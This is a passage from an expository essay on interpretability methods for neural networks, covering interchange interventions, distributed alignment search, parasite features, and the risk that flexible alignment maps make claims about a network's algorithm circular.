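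A score of 75% is only 25 percentage points better than the score from swapping units that have no effect on the output. Those swaps would score 50%, because in half of the 256 combinations the base and the source have the same value for the comparison, so the circuit predicts no change. If the base and the source are always the same input, interchange-intervention accuracy is just ordinary accuracy, which doesn't test intermediate variables.

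### Distributed alignment search

In our network, each comparison has its own pair of units, but trained networks often spread a variable across many units that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, so it should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

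h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input 1,1.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for the first input. We run the network on 0,1 and replace h₁ with its value for 1,1, which is 0.60. If the guess is right, both inputs now count as 1, so the output should be "true" under AND. But h₂ is still 0.94, the sum is only 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

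The guess was wrong because the two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂. We can then replace the first coordinate and restore the original rotation, which gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true". We changed only the alignment map and kept the same network and algorithm.

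*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates that each variable may occupy. A program starts with a random rotation and performs many interchange interventions. After each batch, it uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's outputs come closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed.

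Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network trained on the same task as our circuit, with objects in place of digits. For an algorithm with a variable for each pair, the best rotation reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% in the first layer, while a search over groups of individual units reached only 60%. The accuracies were measured on the combinations used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts. The network solves the task perfectly, and so does a rival algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. No rotation for the rival scored above 55%, so in this case interventions distinguished two algorithms that give the same answers.

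Geiger and colleagues' second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. They trained the language model BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They tested an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". The best rotation scored 100%. But they found that they could split the activations for this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, so those activations stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Replacing both words also replaces whatever relation the later layers work out from them, so the test gives the same result either way. The same check failed to split the variables in the first experiment, which supports the claim that the first network had compared the objects.

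Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the first task no better than chance. No rotation helped in small networks, but accuracy rose in networks with far more hidden units than inputs, because a larger random network offers more combinations of activations that happen to affect the output in the right way. Researchers therefore need to compare a high accuracy after a search with the accuracy that the same search reaches on an untrained network of the same size.

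### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough that a computer could check a very large number of explanations.

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Logic gates can compute XOR in many ways, two of which appear here:

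| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the second and third columns and outputs 1 if both are 1. The other computes the fourth and fifth columns and outputs 1 if either is 1.

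Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies for finding the algorithm. In the first, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its units. The team removed different sets of units and connections by computer and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they searched for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate by counting some of the unit's activations as 0 and the rest as 1. The gates had to be consistent with one another from the inputs to the output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

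A simpler network shows how one set of activations can fit several interpretations. Its first unit adds the two inputs, and its second subtracts their sum from 2. The third unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's, and the fourth does the reverse. Both replace negative results with zero. The output is 1 minus half the sum of the third and fourth units.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit | Output |
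|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If we count an activation of 1 or 2 as "true", the first unit computes "at least one input is 1" and the second computes "not both are 1". The third unit must then combine these results to compute whether both inputs are 1. If we count only 2 as "true", the first unit already computes "both are 1" and the second computes "neither is 1", so the third and fourth units only pass these results on. Both interpretations fit the activations for all four input combinations, but they place the computation in different layers.

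The second strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tested different ways of assigning groups of the network's units to each algorithm's gates. They found 159 assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, not counting those contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had such assignments, so even this causal test could not distinguish them.

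They repeated the experiment with many networks, varying the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true numbers for the first strategy are higher, because the computer checked only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

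The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The decrease was statistically significant up to four gates and levelled off after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently and may have fewer to spare for each. With the first strategy, adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. With the second, it made no significant difference.

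These counts are large partly because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four inputs, which gives just 16 combinations of base and source and makes an intervention test unusually easy to pass. But neither point explains away the perfect assignments for two different algorithms.

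### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two explanations both predict what a network will do, or both let engineers control it, it may not matter which is true. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network implements one of the algorithms rather than the other.

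Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They think stricter tests are more promising. Full causal abstraction must account for all of a network's states, while interchange-intervention accuracy covers only the units researchers have assigned to a variable. A test could also require researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no effect.

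Requiring a unique explanation may also be too strict. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can inspect and change any part of a network, so they may find an intervention for which two explanations predict different results.

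Toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, which are far larger and train on far more complex data. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one perfect circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Larger networks can therefore have many circuits too, although telling two digits apart is still a very simple task.

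### Interpretability illusions

Even if only one alignment map passed the test, it could still misdescribe how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described such a case, which they call an *interpretability illusion*. Sutter and colleagues summarise it using two *directions*, which are weighted combinations of activations, such as the rotated coordinates in the AND network. One direction differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other affects the output but normally has the same value for every input.

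Suppose the value along the first direction is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and the value along the second is always 0. A masculine base is then (−1, 0) and a feminine source is (1, 0). Swapping either value alone doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore the first and the second is the same in both. Now suppose an alignment map picks out the diagonal halfway between the two directions. Matching the source's position along this diagonal moves the base by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The second value is now 1 instead of 0, which may change the output. Such a change would make the network appear to store gender along the diagonal and use it, even though ordinary inputs never change the second value.

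Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose the activations along both directions are −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and later layers use only the second direction. The diagonal is then a natural way to describe how the network stores gender, even though its component along the first direction has no effect. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that an explanation found by distributed alignment search is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the network.

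An intervention that changes the output gives researchers a way to control the network. But it is misleading about how the network normally reaches its output whenever it works through a direction along which ordinary inputs never change the activations. Researchers can check for this by recording whether activations along the direction that affects the output also vary with the feature when nobody intervenes.

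### Parasite features

This check is less helpful if ordinary inputs do change the direction that affects the output, but for a different reason. Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". A direction in one of its layers controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron to this layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing weights. Like our unused copy of x₁, this neuron has no effect on the model's behaviour.

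Now consider a false algorithm in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Write each state as (gender, number), where number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). If the alignment map can be any reversible linear function, an interchange intervention has the form

new state = base + (source's reading − base's reading) × w

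where the reading is the position along one direction, and w is the change the map makes for each unit of difference. Let the map read the gender neuron and let w be (1, 1). With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the new state is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The number is now plural, so the model writes "are", as the false algorithm predicts. If both subjects are masculine, the readings are the same and nothing changes.

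The intervention therefore appears to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The alignment map creates the connection between gender and number. Sutter and colleagues call a variable created by an alignment map like this a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some feature, with a *steering direction*, which changes the output, even though the two are causally unrelated in the model. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' case, the model normally uses the steering direction, which makes "the keys" take "are".

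They prove that a reversible linear map can always connect two such directions if the directions are not parallel and

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

The two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of zero along the discriminative direction, each more than d away, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. The output changes when a state passes a threshold along the steering direction, at distance s on either side of zero. Max is the furthest any ordinary state lies from zero along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a threshold. The right side is the least amplification that always pushes a state across a threshold when the base and the source come from different groups. The left side is the most amplification that can be used without pushing a state across when they come from the same group. Under the condition, some amplification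 meets both requirements.

A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups, so the groups must be further apart to begin with. In our example, the diagonal rotation moves "the man" only to (0, 0), which is neither singular nor plural. If the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3 instead, the state would end at (0, 2), which is plural. Restricting researchers to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't exclude them.

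### Parasite features in language models

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations and then applies a reversible linear function to two of the rotated coordinates. They first tested the false gender algorithm on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, without adding any neuron. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 more. In many layers, the more flexible map could make the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, and it did so more strongly than a rotation did.

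They repeated the test with two other models, measuring how much the intervention increased the odds of the intended verb form relative to the other form. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best flexible map multiplied the odds by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12, so allowing only rotations gave no protection in that model.

The false gender algorithm fails a much simpler test. These models write "the woman is", so nobody who had looked at their outputs would propose it. Sutter and colleagues agree that such an algorithm is harmless and use it to show how easily the method can find one. Their second experiment is more worrying because it concerns an algorithm that gives correct answers and that other researchers had seriously proposed.

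The algorithm adds two-digit numbers by the method taught in school, with a carry variable that is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. Giving 27 + 64 the carry from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, solves more than 99% of such sums. Earlier work had not found a rotation that matched the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map matched it. Someone who looked only at the map's interchange-intervention accuracy might conclude that Llama uses the school method.

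Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, they moved prompts around in the two coordinates that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the perpendicular one. For a real feature, the two directions should roughly coincide. When they fitted the same kind of map to subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

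They also removed the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13. If Llama used the two coordinates to carry, removing them should have made it get many sums wrong. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on them, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, and the fall was slightly larger than for random coordinates.

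The third test seems the most persuasive. They trained new maps in which the carry variable changed the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For an amount of 7, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 84. No sensible method of addition works this way, but the maps reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every amount. Since maps with the wrong carry also pass the test, passing it is poor evidence that the network uses a carry of 10.

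A similar map worked for a quite different task, in which Llama classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. Sutter and colleagues found a map through which the topic, entertainment or food, controlled the answer, although topic should have nothing to do with sentiment. On new sentences, the map made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

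The definition of a parasite feature requires two directions to be causally unrelated, but Sutter and colleagues do not define this precisely. They instead offer two sufficient conditions: the features are unrelated in the data, as gender and number are, or moving along one direction does not affect what the other does in the model. Whether a feature is a parasite may therefore be debatable when the two variables are related, as a carry and a sum are.

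Finding a parasite does not prove that the real variable is absent either. Llama may store a carry in a form that no linear map can pick out, as other networks seem to do with some variables. Looking for it would require a more flexible map, which would also make parasites easier to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under certain assumptions, researchers can align any algorithm with any network if the map can be any reversible function.

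## When the inference is circular

If researchers may use any reversible map, they can align a network with whichever algorithm they name, so a perfect alignment is no evidence of which one the network implements. Inferring the algorithm from such an alignment is circular, because researchers have produced or labelled the evidence by assuming the conclusion, and it could not have come out otherwise.

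One way to test for circularity is to ask whether the procedure could have shown that the network does not implement the algorithm, if that were true. If the procedure would have given the same result whether or not the network implements the algorithm, that result has a probability of 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result does not change the odds that the network implements the algorithm.

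Evidence can be weak without being circular. A network's correct sums cannot distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, but incorrect sums would have counted against both. In intermediate cases, a procedure could count against an algorithm but very rarely does.

### Labels taken from the algorithm

Suppose a researcher sees a network turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10, and guesses that it computes 2(x+1). She finds a hidden unit whose activations for these inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8. She labels these activations "x+1 is 2", "x+1 is 3", "x+1 is 4" and "x+1 is 5", and reports that the network first computes x+1, as the algorithm requires.

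The researcher could have assigned the same labels to any unit with four different activations, even one that copied the input. Here the activations equal 2x, the intermediate value of the other algorithm, 2x+2. She guessed the algorithm from the task, took her labels from that guess, and then counted the labels as confirmation of it.

She could have made a prediction that might fail. If she sets the unit to 8 while the input is 1, the output should change from 4 to 10. If the later layers ignore the unit, the output will stay at 4. This would test whether the network uses the unit, although 2x+2 also predicts 10.

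Adjusting the algorithm to fit the network can make the inference circular, just as choosing labels to fit the algorithm can. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost matches the four-digit circuit but treats one unequal pair as equal, and so gives a wrong answer. We could say that the network misrepresents this pair, or we could add the same exception to the algorithm, which would then fit perfectly. A researcher who always adds the exception will never find that a network got an intermediate step wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more, even though it fits slightly less well.

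### Triviality arguments

Philosophers discussed this problem with labels long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if implementation requires only a mapping from physical states to an algorithm's states, every ordinary object implements every algorithm with a finite set of states. For example, by that standard a rock computes 2(x+1) once we label its successive states "3", "4" and "8".

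John Searle made a similar argument in 1992 about the wall behind him. He thought it had so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements would match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

Both arguments are meant to discredit the definition of implementation, since nobody believes that walls run word processors. They are also clear examples of circularity. We choose the labels after looking at the sequence the algorithm requires, so any behaviour of the rock would have fit.

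Chalmers tried to block such arguments by requiring distinct parts with the right causal relations. Putnam treated each state as a single unit, whereas Chalmers described a computation by a list of values, each of which needs its own physical part.

For the four-digit circuit, this means one part must hold the result of the first comparison and another the result of the second. If something changes the first part, the second must stay as it was, and the answer must change as the circuit predicts. A rock has no such parts. The trained networks that researchers study do have parts that affect one another, so Chalmers's requirement is harder to apply to them, and the result depends on what may count as a part.

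### Choosing and testing a hypothesis with the same data

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues called another kind of circularity *double dipping* in a 2009 paper on brain research. For example, a researcher might use a brain scan to find the spots that respond most strongly to faces, then use the same scan to report how strongly they respond. Some of those spots will have been chosen because of random variation, so the reported response will be too large.

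The same thing happens with units in a network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units that switch on and off at random, and a researcher looks for one that is on exactly when two objects match. If she records 16 inputs, the best unit will usually be right for at least 14 of them. On 16 new inputs, the same unit would be right for about 8.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows how large this effect can be with alignment maps. The researchers repeated the earlier object-pair experiment, including the rival algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. A flexible map trained for this rival on 1,000 interchange interventions scored over 99% on those same interventions. When trained on 1,280,000, the map never scored above 55%, even on its training interventions. Someone who had used the 1,000 interventions for both training and testing would have concluded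 that the network implements this algorithm.

The usual remedy is to choose the hypothesis with one set of data and test it with another. This fails if the researcher also uses the test data to choose, for example by trying 20 algorithms on it and reporting the one with the highest score.

### Training a map on the algorithm's answers

Distributed alignment search can look circular because it trains the map on the algorithm's outputs. Agreement on the training interventions would show only that the training had worked.

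The procedure is not circular if researchers test the finished map on *held-out* interventions, which were not used in training, because the map can fail that test. For the algorithm that uses the identity of the first object, accuracy on held-out interventions stayed at around 50% for every type of map, about what guessing would give. So a map trained on an algorithm's answers can still produce evidence against that algorithm.

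A successful map between a network and an algorithm is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm if such a map would often succeed with networks that do not. A flexible map may succeed because it computes part of the algorithm itself.

### A map that does the missing computation

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit for the four-digit task. Call the digits a₁ to a₄. The original circuit checks whether a₁ = a₂ and whether a₃ = a₄, then compares the two results. The second circuit has these two intermediate values:

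- d₁ is 1 if a₁ = a₂, and 0 otherwise.
- d₂ is the final answer, which the circuit gets from all four digits in one step.

The circuit could look up d₂ in a table with 16 entries. Its output is a copy of d₂. No part of the circuit holds the result of comparing a₃ with a₄.

In the input 1,0,1,1, the first two digits differ, so d₁ is 0. The last two are equal, so the two comparisons disagree, and d₂ is 0. We can replace the pair (d₁, d₂) with (d₁, e), where e is 1 if d₁ = d₂ and 0 otherwise. Here d₁ and d₂ are both 0, so e is 1, which is correct because a₃ = a₄.

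This works for all 16 inputs. The final answer tells us whether the two comparisons agree, so anyone who knows the answer and the first comparison can work out the second. The recoding is also reversible, because comparing d₁ with e gives d₂ again. It therefore qualifies as an alignment map, and the circuit passes every interchange intervention for an algorithm with two separate comparisons. Here is one of them:

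| Run | d₁ | e | d₂, the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1,0,1,1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 1,1,0,1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with the source's e | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the swap, both comparisons count as "different", so the algorithm predicts 1, and the circuit outputs 1. But d₂ was 0 in both original runs. The 1 comes from the map, which compared d₁ with the new e to translate the swapped pair back into the circuit's own values.

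Without the recoding, the circuit fails because nothing in it depends on d₁. Replacing d₁ alone never changes the answer, whereas in the algorithm, changing the first comparison always does. Geiger and colleagues point out that interventions through the recoding have to replace the circuit's rules as well as its values. For example, to make the first comparison count as "equal" for every input, the intervention must set d₁ to 1 and give d₂ a new rule that checks only whether a₃ = a₄, which adds the comparison that the circuit lacked.

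We can even recode the input digits before any circuit processes them, by replacing (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) with a₁, the result of a₁ = a₂, a₃, and the result of a₃ = a₄. This recoding is also reversible. Swapping one of the results and translating back gives four other digits, which a network that solves the task will also answer correctly. Interchange-intervention accuracy under this map is therefore the same as ordinary accuracy. Every network that solves the task will pass, so the test can't show that such a network doesn't implement the algorithm.

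*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not show where in a system each of the algorithm's variables is represented. In the second circuit, a₃ = a₄ has no location of its own and exists only as a relation between d₁ and d₂. Chalmers's requirement for separate parts excludes this circuit only if such a relation does not count as a part.

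Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm in a minimal sense, because the recoding lets someone control the circuit's answers through the algorithm's variables. They also acknowledge the strong intuition that it does not *really* implement the algorithm, and they attribute this to intuitions about what makes a good explanation. But in reports about trained networks, "implements" usually means that the network carries out the algorithm's steps, and this circuit does not carry out the second comparison as a step.

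### A map for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a suitable map exists in a very wide range of cases. Its theorem, from 2025, makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activations makes the network give that output without a tie.
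4. The network is big enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The map has one reversible function per layer, and these functions may be as complicated as necessary.

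The proof relies on a layer having far more possible activation patterns than a countable set of inputs can use. First, it gives each pattern that occurs a code, which is a list of numbers, any one of which identifies the whole pattern. By the second assumption, each number also identifies the input, so someone could work out any of the algorithm's variables from it.

An intervention mixes numbers from different runs, which usually produces a code that no ordinary input has. The proof maps each new code to an unused pattern that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm would for that code. The third assumption guarantees at least one pattern for each output. Small changes to that pattern don't change the output, so there are always enough patterns for all the new codes.

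The resulting map amounts to a table of the algorithm's answers, much like Ned Block's conversation machine. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and produce each output when given suitable activations. The paper describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Texts are countable because they are finite strings of tokens from a fixed list. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. In the small network that compares pairs of objects, no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model may have too few activations to make every token the most likely, but earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

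Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because it applies even when the definition of implementation requires the right causal relations. They also compare it with results such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. These results also put no limits on the mapping between the two, which may be why even the governor can be redescribed as a predictor.

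### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a map exists, but training might never find it. The researchers therefore trained maps made from reversible neural networks and compared them with linear maps. They also tried the maps on untrained networks, whose random weights cannot solve the task. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they violate its fifth assumption.

The small network that compares pairs of objects has three hidden layers of 16 units each, and each object is a list of four numbers. The algorithm being tested makes two separate comparisons. In the trained network, non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, while linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first. The linear results alone could suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and then discards them. On the untrained network, the most complex map scored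 over 80% in the best of five attempts.

The researchers then used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of completing sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest learned the task, yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. The researchers trained these maps on a million interventions and tested them on sentences that were not in the training data.

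The maps were tested on held-out interventions, so they could have failed, and the calculations were not strictly circular. But the maps also succeeded with random networks that cannot do the task, and a test that such networks pass gives almost no support to a claim about a trained one. The most likely explanation is that a random network preserves the information in its input, and the map learns the task from the algorithm's answers.

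Geiger and colleagues report that the maps for the algorithm that uses the identity of the first object were very hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The other algorithms in these experiments did not have this problem. The difference is probably because inputs with the same results for both comparisons have very similar activations, so a map needs a great deal of capacity to distinguish their first objects.

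In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm the network used, because they had trained it to use that one. The network received three pairs of objects. Write A, B and C for whether the objects in the first, second and third pairs are equal. The correct answer is given by either of these formulas:

(A and B) or (B and C)
B and (A or C)

The two formulas, like 2x+2 and 2(x+1), always give the same output but have different intermediate values. The researchers trained one network so that swapping certain units in its second layer had the effects predicted by the first formula. In that layer, a linear map then scored about 100% for the first formula and about 75% for the second. For a network trained on the second formula, the scores were about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. Non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference in the first network and scored perfectly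 for both formulas in the second, so using them, one would also have credited each network with the algorithm it was not trained to use.

### Allowing only linear maps

Linear maps distinguished the two formulas, and they also rule out the recoding of d₁ and d₂. If a linear map splits the activations into two parts and an intervention swaps one, the circuit's output depends on a weighted sum of one quantity from the base and one from the source. No weighted sum can be high when two results are the same and low when they differ, so no linear map can make the second circuit pass every intervention.

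The restriction to linear maps still needs a justification. One is that a unit first computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that a linear map can read. Linear maps are therefore a sensible place to start, but they may miss information that later layers can use and that takes several steps to extract.

Another justification is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store the variables they use in linear form. Many studies have found linear variables in language models, including ones for sentiment, facts and the state of a game, but most looked only for linear ones. It would be circular to cite their successes as evidence that all variables are linear, and then use that hypothesis to exclude other maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* itself raises the question of what such methods can teach us about hypotheses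 they assume.

The linear hypothesis has known exceptions in small networks. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a non-linear form, although some variables need several dimensions. *Parasite Features* points to growing evidence that models may use representations too complex for the linear hypothesis. It recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check the results carefully.

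The experiment with the two formulas is weaker support for linear maps than it looks, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the intermediate values in particular units, where a linear map was bound to detect them. The result shows that a linear map can identify an algorithm stored this way and gives a close rival a lower score, but not what it would detect if the network had stored the values differently.

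Even linear maps can perform part of the task themselves. In Pythia, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had partly learned it. Parasite features can also arise with linear maps. Restricting the map makes it harder for an algorithm to pass by accident, but a failure may then mean only that the network stores its variables in another form.

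### Weighing a map's complexity against its accuracy

Instead of setting a fixed limit, researchers could prefer the simplest map that gives a high score. The largest Pythia model in the experiments, with 410 million weights, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Simpler maps therefore became sufficient for a high score as the model learned, even though the best score barely changed.

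The eight-layer map's score is therefore no evidence of what the model has learned, but a high score with a linear map is some evidence, because the untrained model does not reach it.

But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Suppose a linear map scores 90% for one algorithm and a two-layer map scores 98% for another. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine which to prefer, and the ranking may change if we measure complexity by the number of weights instead of the number of layers. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and tried subtracting a control score, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors, but they did not settle on one method.

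Even a simple map can perform all the computation that the circuit lacks. The recoding of d₁ and d₂ needs only one comparison, so almost any measure would count it as simple. But the circuit lacks exactly one of the algorithm's comparisons, and the map supplies it. A map that multiplies can't be good evidence that a network multiplies, however small the map is. Comparing the map's complexity with that of the step it is supposed to reveal would therefore be more useful than judging the map's complexity alone.

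### Requiring new predictions

Geiger and colleagues put no general limit on the maps and keep their minimal definition of implementation. But they think an alignment explains a system's behaviour well only if it helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Prediction matters because researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, they may want to know how it will change with more training, and most tasks have no precise boundary.

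Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two results agree. If the child makes two separate comparisons, we would expect her to still succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. But if the second circuit gets d₂ from a table, it needs new entries for the arrows, even if another part of it can already compare them. We would then be wrong to predict its behaviour from the two-comparison algorithm.

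An experiment with Pythia supports this approach. The main tests used new sentences, but the names could have appeared in the training data. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, even a complex map failed on the untrained model with 410 million weights. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear map scored fairly high. The alignment with the untrained model had probably depended on particular names, while the alignment with the trained model remains plausible.

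Testing the map on new examples is not always enough. In the tasks with pairs of objects, the researchers drew the numbers for each object at random, so almost every test object was new to the map. The untrained network still scored over 80%, and networks trained on one formula still passed as implementing the other. New objects of the same kind do not help if the map itself has learned a general way to do the computation. Researchers have to change something that the network and the map would handle differently, and decide in advance which changes the claim should hold under.

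The predictions must also be about the network alone. If researchers need the map to produce the right answer, the map may again be responsible for the success. A better test is to use an alignment found on one set of inputs to predict when the unaltered network will answer correctly on another. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others that did this for language models with linear maps. Variables found in one version of a task helped predict the models' answers in changed versions, such as a question about whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This is some evidence for linear maps beyond alignment scores, at least for these tasks.

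## Evidence that separates one algorithm from another

An experiment can distinguish two algorithms only if they predict different results. Correct outputs and flexible alignment maps often cannot distinguish them, so researchers have looked for differences elsewhere, such as in what a network learns next, how it behaves on unusual inputs, and how many layers a procedure needs.

### How quickly a network learns something new

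Morrison proposed that a network's algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other tasks, and compared the numbers in a formula to knobs. Suppose a network has learned 2x+2 and is retrained on a new function. If the network doubles x and then adds two, retraining has to turn one knob to reach 4x+2 but two to reach 4x+4. If the network adds one and then doubles, retraining has to turn one knob to reach 4x+4, or 4(x+1), but two to reach 4x+2, or 4(x+½). If the network has memorised four answers, retraining has to change all four for either function.

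| Input | 2x+2 | 4x+2 | 4x+4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 20 |

(Morrison's own table has 18 as the last value of 4x+4, which is a slip.)

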